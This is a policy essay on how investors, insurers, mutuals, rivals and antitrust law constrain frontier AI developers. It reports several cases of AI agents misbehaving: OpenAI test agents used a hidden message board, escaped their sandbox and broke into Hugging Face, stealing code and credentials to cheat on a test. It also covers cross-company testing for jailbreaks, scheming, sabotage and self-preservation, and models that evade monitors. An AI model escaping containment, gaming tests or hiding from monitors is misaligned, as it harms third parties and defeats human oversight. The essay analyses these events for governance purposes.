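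Zuckerberg seems to respond to the share price. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had fallen by more than 60% that year, the investment firm Altimeter published a letter urging him to cut staff and spend less on virtual reality. Two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 job cuts. Altimeter wasn't the only critic, and Meta may have been planning the cuts already. Still, a company that pays its staff partly in shares can't ignore a falling price, even when one person controls the votes.

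### Which way investors have pushed

Altimeter wanted more profit, and most investors who have pressured AI developers seem to have wanted the same. The *Harvard Law Review* has argued that an AI company's stakeholders generally push it toward profit.

OpenAI's investors had no votes over the nonprofit board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that pressure from investors and a revolt by employees brought him back four days later, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left. Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Another investor, Thrive Capital, had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

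OpenAI's board had accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", so the investors were not openly arguing against safety. But they helped reverse a decision by the only body that could dismiss him. Anthropic's trust has better legal protection from investors than OpenAI's board did, though investors could still put the same kind of pressure on it through the staff.

A few people have put money into developers to make them safer. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who had worked for the foundation, became a director in 2021 and was one of the four who dismissed Altman. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, fears that AI could cause human extinction and worries about the race between developers. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which also helped to create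 another competitor in that race.

It is hard to find a case where an investor made a developer delay or withdraw a model for safety reasons. There may have been some, because investors can speak privately with a chief executive and leave no public record.

Investors have the most leverage just before a developer needs money, and Anthropic doesn't need any now. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which raised about $81 billion more. But he puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, so unless its revenue grows very fast, it will have to go back to investors. They could then attach conditions, such as an outside evaluation before each large training run, but only if they wanted those conditions more than a share of the next offering.

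### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer can restrain a company in many of the ways a regulator can. Before selling a policy, an insurer asks how the company manages its risks, and may send inspectors. It can charge more for bad practice, insist on particular precautions, refuse to pay if the company drops them, or refuse to insure the company.

In 1752 Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire insurer in Philadelphia. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit it with encouraging brick construction and better firefighting equipment. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute's ratings stay honest because the insurers pay for crashes. If the law required AI developers to carry liability insurance, their insurers would have the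 same reason to want accurate ratings of AI models.

But insurance also makes people less careful, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's conditions and inspections prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. He thinks this is most likely for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. A developer whose chatbot gives customers bad advice will lose some of them whether or not it has insurance, but the market puts much less pressure on it to prevent accidents that hurt people who aren't its customers.

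In a 2022 article, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued against relying on insurers. According to Trout's summary of the critics' examples, insurers have underpriced risks to win business, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information rather than prevent harm.

Franklin's insurer ran into one of these problems early. In 1781 it stopped covering houses with trees in front of them, because trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later, some of the affected homeowners founded a rival that would cover such houses.

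Cyber insurance is a more recent warning. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that cyber insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about their customers' security, and did not consistently hold customers to their answers. The insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the criminals. Allen (2026) reports these findings in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

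Allen replies that cyber insurers could not see inside their customers' systems and did not pool data on incidents, and that AI insurers could do both from the start. Trout replies that success depends on the kind of customer, the kind of risk and the number of competing insurers. He believes that a single specialist insurer covering a few big developers would avoid much of what went wrong elsewhere. Both may be right, but the market they describe does not exist yet, and the record so far better supports Abraham and Schwarcz.

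### The insurers' retreat

Many insurers have been withdrawing cover for AI rather than regulating it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that W.R. Berkley wanted to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose cover for a lawsuit because the plaintiff alleged that it had used AI. Standard exclusions that any American insurer could adopt took effect in January 2026. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed to use AI exclusions and reports that state commissioners approved over 80% of the requests. Some of these insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, secured the right to use them but said it had no plans to do so.

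Insurers have two good reasons for caution. First, they normally rely on their customers' accidents being unrelated, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model, and one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. Second, insurers know little about how their customers use AI, and less about unreleased models. They also have few past claims to guide them, and these range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

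Lack of data need not rule out insurance. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, observes that the US government already makes insurers put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to require this for the worst AI risks too. A few specialists have also begun to sell cover for AI, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires its customers to pass an outside test every quarter.

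AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, when it was facing claims for billions. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself. A captive would not restrain either company, because no outsider would have money at risk.

Allen argues that many companies treat an activity they can't insure as almost forbidden. His example is the Iranian oil trade in 2012, when sanctions cut tankers off from insurance and ports would not admit them without it. But nobody requires an AI developer to show proof of insurance. Anthropic paid for its copyright settlement itself and kept training models. So the exclusions probably do more to discourage small businesses from using AI than to make developers careful.

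Allen proposes four remedies:

1. A national database of AI incidents. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as American pilots do, and the law would require reports of severe ones.
2. A working group of federal and state officials to decide how broad the exclusions should be, and to set a deadline for insurers to say whether each kind of policy covers AI.
3. A federal backstop for catastrophes. On one sketch he cites, private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund the next few tens of billions, with the government standing behind both.
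4. Licences for private organisations that verify AI systems against measurable standards, so that insurers have something to rely on.

The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea behind the fourth proposal, paid for Allen's paper. The database is the most convincing of the four, and even Schwarcz and Wolff want one. The backstop is riskier, because a developer that expects the government to pay for a catastrophe has less reason to prevent it. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in three layers but would make the private cover compulsory.

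The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated and that a market will develop as it did for cyber risks. They could well be right about ordinary claims, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

### A trillion-dollar accident

Even if insurers come back, their policies may be too small to give them much reason to care about the worst accidents. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If an insurer sells it a policy capped at $5 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million. The remaining $8.95 billion of expected harm each year falls on everyone else.

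Now suppose that extra testing would halve the risk at a cost of $2 billion a year. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth doing. But it would save the developer only $500 million and the insurer $25 million, so neither would choose to pay for it.

The insurer could demand the testing as a condition of cover and leave the developer to pay. But the developer could then offer another insurer slightly more than $25 million in extra premium to skip the tests, and both would be better off. Cheap precautions are more likely to be adopted. If a $10 million team of inspectors could halve the risk, the first insurer would gain by hiring them.

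Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for the harm it might do. Even Anthropic, which investors value at well over $1 trillion, could be judgment-proof. Victims can collect only what is left after the disaster, and shares in a company that had just done $1 trillion of damage might be worth very little. An insurer pays only when the developer is legally liable, and nobody is sure how courts would treat, for example, a terrorist's use of a model whose weights the developer had released.

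### A mutual insurer

In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the leading developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The paper argues that ordinary lawsuits can't do this job, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, without any expert investigation of what went wrong.

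Kvist, Dattani and Trout have all worked for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and certification. Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Dattani, who used to help run METR, helped found the company. *AIUC $40m* (Neely 2026) reports that it has raised $40 million. A new mutual would need people to write its standards and price its risks, and AIUC would be an obvious firm to ask. Trout did his 2025 research before he joined AIUC, without its money, and reached much the same conclusion.

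A mutual is appealing because it gives the people who know most about a developer's work a reason to worry about it. Suppose five developers each put $6 billion into a common fund, and an accident at one of them uses up all $30 billion. The other four lose $24 billion between them, so each has a motive to inspect its rivals, and its engineers would understand what they saw. A mutual would also remove the problem of the second insurer if developers were required to insure only with it.

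Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests another way to create this motive. If the law made every developer liable for part of the damage that any of them caused, they might form a mutual insurer without being told to, as many large American law firms have done.

In the trillion-dollar accident example, though, a $30 billion fund would have an expected loss of $300 million a year. That is six times what the ordinary insurer stood to lose, but still only 3% of the harm. A loss that size would justify hiring a large staff of inspectors, but not spending $2 billion on testing.

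The five members would also share interests, and might all prefer a weak standard to an expensive one. An engineer from one developer may have the same blind spots as the engineers she is reviewing. Expelling a member would also cost the mutual a fifth of its contributions.

Developers also might not join a mutual. In his 2025 article, Trout concluded that one was unlikely to form without government intervention. He recommended a law that would require developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine risks, and forbid them to use captive insurers instead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists a developers' mutual as one possible tool for the worst risks, alongside government backstops and bonds whose buyers lose their money if a catastrophe happens.

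### The nuclear comparison

American nuclear power companies already have something close to what Trout, Kvist and Dattani want. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. The head of a badly run plant has to face the heads of all the others, who know that one more accident could end the industry.

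The accident also left the plant's owner with a clean-up bill of about $1 billion and only $300 million of insurance to pay it. In 1980, power companies formed a mutual to insure one another against such losses. The mutual, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The government tightened its own rules in the same period, so the improvement can't all be due to INPO and the mutual.

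The mutual mainly covers damage to the plants and the cost of outages. Claims by the public come under a separate scheme, which Congress created in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act. Each plant buys $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

A nuclear meltdown ruins the plant, so an insurer that wants to protect the plant also protects the people who live near it. Most AI catastrophes would leave the developer's property undamaged. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, a mutual that covered only its members' property would pay nothing. An AI mutual would have to cover harm to third parties from the beginning, and in nuclear insurance that coverage needed an act of Congress.

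Power companies could also be open with one another because most had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers review an incident might reveal how its next model works. Allen adds that reactors are few, stay in one place and have a single federal regulator, whereas a fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

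Peer pressure did not always work even among power companies. The political scientist Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that senior managers were to blame, and the two most senior executives left. The directors had a strong reason to listen, because the plant could not reopen until the commission was satisfied. An AI mutual could threaten to expel a reckless member, but the member could carry on uninsured unless the law required insurance.

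## Rivals that compete, test and expose one another

Rival developers have technical knowledge that customers and insurers lack, and they gain when a competitor's customers leave. They can offer an alternative, publicise the competitor's faults, test its models, or sue it.

### What a rival needs

To offer a safer alternative, a rival needs a comparable product, enough computing power to serve new customers, and buyers who can tell that its product is safer. The last is the hardest, because a customer such as a bank can easily compare two developers' prices but not how closely they monitor their unreleased models.

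To expose a developer's fault, a rival has to know about it and be believed despite profiting from the accusation. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, has looked for flaws in widely used software, including Microsoft's and Apple's. It tells the maker privately and normally publishes the details after 90 days, even if the maker hasn't finished a fix. In January 2015 it published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to repair it, and Microsoft complained. Few people dismiss the team's reports as marketing, because other experts can reproduce its findings and Google's own products face the same deadline. An AI developer could set up a similar team to examine its rivals' released models.

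A rival might also learn about a fault from someone it has hired, but using that knowledge is legally risky. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued OpenAI over trade secrets that an xAI engineer had allegedly taken. The judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced him to steal them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI appealed in July. OpenAI has won so far, but a developer that published what a recruit told it about his old employer's safety tests could expect a similar lawsuit.

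Anyone can use a released model, though the developer's terms may restrict what a competitor does with it. A competitor needs the developer's invitation to test an unreleased model.

A company generally can't sue a rival just for endangering the public, because it needs a legal injury of its own. American false advertising law sometimes lets a company sue over business it lost to a rival's misleading claims. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink labelled "pomegranate blueberry" that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the suit even though a federal agency regulated juice labels, partly because competitors may notice misleading marketing sooner than regulators do. (A jury later sided with Coca-Cola.) An AI developer that lost a hospital contract because a competitor had lied about its safety tests might be able to bring a similar case.

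### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both companies switched off some of their models' external safeguards because these would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas and compared them with its own models:

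- In tests of conflicting instructions, users tried to make a model break rules that the system's operator had set, for example by revealing a password. The Claude models did very well, and both matched OpenAI's o3 with a perfect score on one password test.
- Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's trained-in safeguards. The Claude models resisted them less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario Claude drew level with o3 after OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader.
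- On factual questions that tempted models to make things up, the Claude models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong.
- In tests of scheming, where a model might deceive people to get its way, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before acting.

Anthropic used simulated scenarios to test four of OpenAI's models for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery of users, and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 did best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

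These were embarrassing findings about models that powered ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI linked to them from its own report. But it had launched GPT-5 earlier that month, so it could say it had already reduced some of the problems.

Each company let the other test only models that the public could already use. Neither gave the other access to its training process or its internal use of AI, although the breaches of 2026 happened during internal training and testing. OpenAI also warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

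Some of OpenAI's tests were also poorly suited to finding Claude's weaknesses. To test how Claude handled conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed prompts that people had used to fool particular OpenAI models. Claude's good scores show that tricks designed for OpenAI's models don't work well on it, but tricks designed for Claude might. Anthropic's tests added more variety, including some on subjects that OpenAI described as specialised, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing. But OpenAI found that Anthropic had mostly identified problems OpenAI was already working on. The two companies may have found the most important problems, or they may have had the same blind spots.

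Access was also fragile. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the exercise. Still, a developer will always have a good excuse to keep a competitor out, because a competitor can copy what it sees. One solution would be for the rival to write the tests and for embedded evaluators to run them, so that unreleased models benefit from the rival's expertise without its staff having access to them.

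### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it during its early years. He started xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year, claiming it had abandoned its charitable purpose to make money. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted damages, Sam Altman's removal from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. Reports of the sum he sought from OpenAI and Microsoft range from $134 billion to $180 billion.

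The trial took about three weeks in the spring of 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a nine-person advisory jury decided within two hours that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict on 18 May. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk promised to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer.

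Musk got none of what he asked for, but the case made information public. Unlike auditors or journalists, courts can compel people to testify and hand over documents. In October 2025, for example, Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He had written it for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman. His testimony is informative regardless of Musk's motives for suing.

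Musk's motives matter more in judging the remedies. Taking away OpenAI's for-profit status would have made it much harder for his main competitor to raise money, whatever the effect on safety. He also did not hold his own company to the standard he wanted a court to impose on OpenAI. CNBC reported that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024, a few months after he first sued.

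Few rivals could bring a similar case, because Musk sued as an early donor, not a competitor. Companies can also settle disputes privately. Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025, alleging that the two had shut out competing chatbots. Apple settled, and AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the judge would not reveal the terms even to OpenAI, the remaining defendant.

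### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can make developers safer without lawsuits. He thinks a careful company should show that a responsible practice is possible, and that market pressure will then lead others to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top", and he doesn't use the term to mean that a careful company should hurry to build powerful AI before a careless one does.

Amodei writes in his November essay that many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

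This is plausible, since developers compete fiercely for researchers. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them. The spread of written safety policies is easier to check. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy on what safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. This sequence fits a race to the top, though rivalry probably explains only part of it. The British government had also asked developers for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised the South Korean and British governments in May 2024 that they would publish them.

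A company can also copy an announcement more easily than a practice. Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators within a day, but the programme OpenAI later created gave them much narrower access. Job candidates can see whether a company has a policy or an evaluator, but they can't easily tell whether it spent an extra three months testing a model. The race to the top should therefore work best for practices that are visible and cheap.

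Companies also copy one another's carelessness. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, partly because it saw little point in stopping while competitors carried on.

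Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that a company pushes its rivals to improve most strongly when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. This pressure may also weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because developers will have less reason to care why a job candidate turned them down.

### Why each company moves too fast

The opposing view is that rivalry mainly rewards speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each developer moves faster than it thinks wise because it can slow itself but not the others. A developer that stopped alone, they say, could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world any safer.

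OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google launched its own chatbot in March 2023. The *New York Times* reported that two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried that month to stop the launch, because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements.

A small example shows why companies might behave like this even if they all know better. Suppose that two developers, A and B, share a market worth $100 billion in profits. Each can test its next model for an extra six months or skip the testing and rush. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it takes $80 billion and leaves $20 billion. But each rushed release also risks an accident that would hurt both companies, and costs each of them an expected $15 billion. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

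| | B tests for longer | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for longer** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 5, B gets 65 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 65, B gets 5 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

If B tests for longer, A gets $65 billion by rushing and $50 billion by testing. If B rushes, A gets $20 billion by rushing and $5 billion by testing. So A does better by rushing in either case, and the same is true of B. They both rush and get $20 billion each, although they could have had $50 billion each if both had tested for longer. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

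In this example, rushing always earns a company an extra $15 billion, so restraint will pay if something removes more than that, as Amodei's race to the top could. Suppose that recruits and customers who prefer a careful company move $20 billion of profit from a lone rusher to its rival. A company that rushes alone then earns $45 billion, less than the $50 billion it would earn if both tested. A company that tests alone earns $25 billion, more than the $20 billion it would earn if both rushed. Both companies would therefore test for longer. If the same people moved only $10 billion, both would still rush. The two views of competition therefore differ mainly about how much a good reputation is worth compared with a head start, and subscribers' behavior so far suggests that the head start is worth more.

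The law could also change the result. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which might be far larger than the harm to the two companies. It would be enough to make a developer that rushes pay for more than $15 billion of the expected harm to others. A fine of that size would also be enough if it were certain to be imposed.

A company might also hold back because it thinks rushing poses a greater danger to itself. If each rush cost both companies an expected $35 billion rather than $15 billion, each would prefer to test for longer whatever the other did. Anthropic's unilateral decision to delay a training run shows that developers don't always rush, but the company announced a delay of only six weeks, and a longer one would presumably have put more of its lead at risk.

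Finally, the companies might restrain each other if they expect to face the same choice many times. Suppose each company tests for longer until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. The first to rush gains $15 billion now but loses $30 billion in each later round. Restraint is then worthwhile if a company values profits in the next round at least a third as much as profits now. If a rush stays hidden for one extra round, that threshold rises to about 58%, so outside verification makes restraint easier to sustain. But a company won't worry about later rounds if it thinks winning this one could put it permanently ahead. Several developers now think they are close to automating AI research, which makes that belief more tempting.

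### When restraint looks like a cartel

A and B could solve this by agreeing to test for longer, which in the example would raise their combined profits from $40 billion to $100 billion. But antitrust law exists to prevent agreements among competitors that delay products and raise profits.

American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs each agreement's effects on competition. An agreement between AI developers to delay models could fall into either group, and good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a group cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself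 is dangerous. AI developers who want to slow down together would have to make a similar argument.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his plan for pacing AI and the leaders of the other three publicly supported it. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They cite the July statement on pacing, signed by employees of several developers, as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

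The subscribers object to private agreements, which their lead lawyer says would themselves be dangerous for AI safety. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The subscribers may have trouble proving that there was an agreement. Four executives who say in public that AI should move more slowly have not necessarily promised one another anything, and none of them named a model that his company would delay. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, and developers have continued to release stronger models since September. Even so, the suit could make executives more cautious about discussing safety with competitors, because plaintiffs who win a private antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

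Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate discussions between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Politicians and officials were mostly hostile to the idea of an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade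 Commission (FTC), doubted that companies were sincere when they asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

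Their suspicion has some basis in history. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit. They said that plastic gave off poisonous fumes in a fire, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The proposal narrowly failed. A plastics company sued one of the steel makers and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. Leading AI developers could similarly agree on a safety test that is too expensive for any smaller company.

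In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether AI developers that coordinate for safety need special protection. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and did not want regulators to start trading competition against other social goals. A third wanted advance regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Only one was clearly open to an exemption, and that expert would have accepted guidance instead.

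Guidance is now scarce. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and asked for comments on possible new guidance only in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. But these letters state only the department's intentions and would not have stopped the subscribers from suing. An act of Congress could prevent such suits, and Lawfare suggests the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information as a model.

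Amodei and Altman both have a point, because they were talking about somewhat different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a waiver, and Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. They can probably also share testing methods and incident reports if they don't discuss prices or release plans. American law generally protects joint appeals to the government, so they can lobby together too, as the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in June when they called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules. But none of this would stop A and B from rushing. That would take a promise not to release or train too soon, which is the kind of agreement that carries the most legal risk.

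Developers could reduce that risk by agreeing on a test rather than a timetable. Each company could release a model as soon as it passed, any newcomer could use the same test, and the FTC could attend the meetings. Unlike most cartels, this arrangement would slow a careless company much more than a careful one. An industry standards body could run it, though the leading developers would have to let outsiders vote on the test.

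### What rivals keep quiet about

Even without an agreement, rivals do not expose everything. They have the strongest motive to expose faults that customers care about and only one company has. For example, Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February 2026 mocked chatbots that carry advertising while OpenAI was preparing to introduce ads in ChatGPT. Viewers could understand the point without technical knowledge and switch to Claude immediately.

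Rivals say less about faults they share, as with the two developers competing for a hospital's contract in the earlier example. In the early 1950s, American cigarette brands advertised that they were milder or better filtered than their competitors, which also reminded smokers that cigarettes might be bad for them. In December 1953, after experiments showed that tobacco tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of several leading companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They agreed to run a joint publicity campaign and pay for research that would cast doubt on the danger.

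AI executives have been much more open than the tobacco companies were. Amodei could have used the Hugging Face breach to win over OpenAI's customers. Instead, he wrote that treating it as one company's failure would be a mistake, and mentioned that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. But a general warning about AI gives customers little reason to prefer one developer to another. Details such as a transcript of a model evading its monitors, or a record of how often staff skipped a test, could lose a developer a contract, so competitors with similar records would be unwise to start comparing them.

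Rivalry also gives developers a respectable reason for secrecy. When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, it said the details would help competitors. Any developer could give the same reason for withholding details that were merely embarrassing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

Once a developer has fixed a fault that its competitors still have, it gains a reason to publicise the fault. It can publish a test that shows customers that its own model passes and the others fail. Rivals are therefore most likely to reveal shared problems that at least one of them has already solved. They have much less reason to publicise a problem that nobody can fix, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

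## One incident followed through the private checks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they copied private code and login credentials, mainly to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR later published accounts of the breach, so readers can trace who knew about the problem, who spoke up and who acted.

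### Who knew, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue | The on-call staff |
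| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline, rebuilt it, and let the tests resume two days later | OpenAI's security responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which noticed that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it | The public |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down | OpenAI |
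| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and realised that they were investigating the same incident | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI's engineers learned what the May sightings meant only from the July audit that Rosenbacke and colleagues mention. OpenAI eventually traced the agents' messages to one another back to 12 May. When the internal service failed in early July, the people in charge of incident response still did not know that the message board existed.

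OpenAI's first public account was more favorable to the company. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said that its security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face stopped the part on its own systems, and the two teams then got in touch. But the alert that made OpenAI act came six days after the break-in had ended and concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know about the breach until Hugging Face announced it.

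### The company that the agents attacked

Hugging Face was the first to recognise the break-in and tell the public. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of the intrusion, while it was still working out whose data the intruder had reached. It also went to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, though. OpenAI's tests ran for another six days, and agents used that time to break further into OpenAI's infrastructure. Hugging Face may not have been solely responsible for ending the intrusion, because many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, but nobody could undo the copying of its code.

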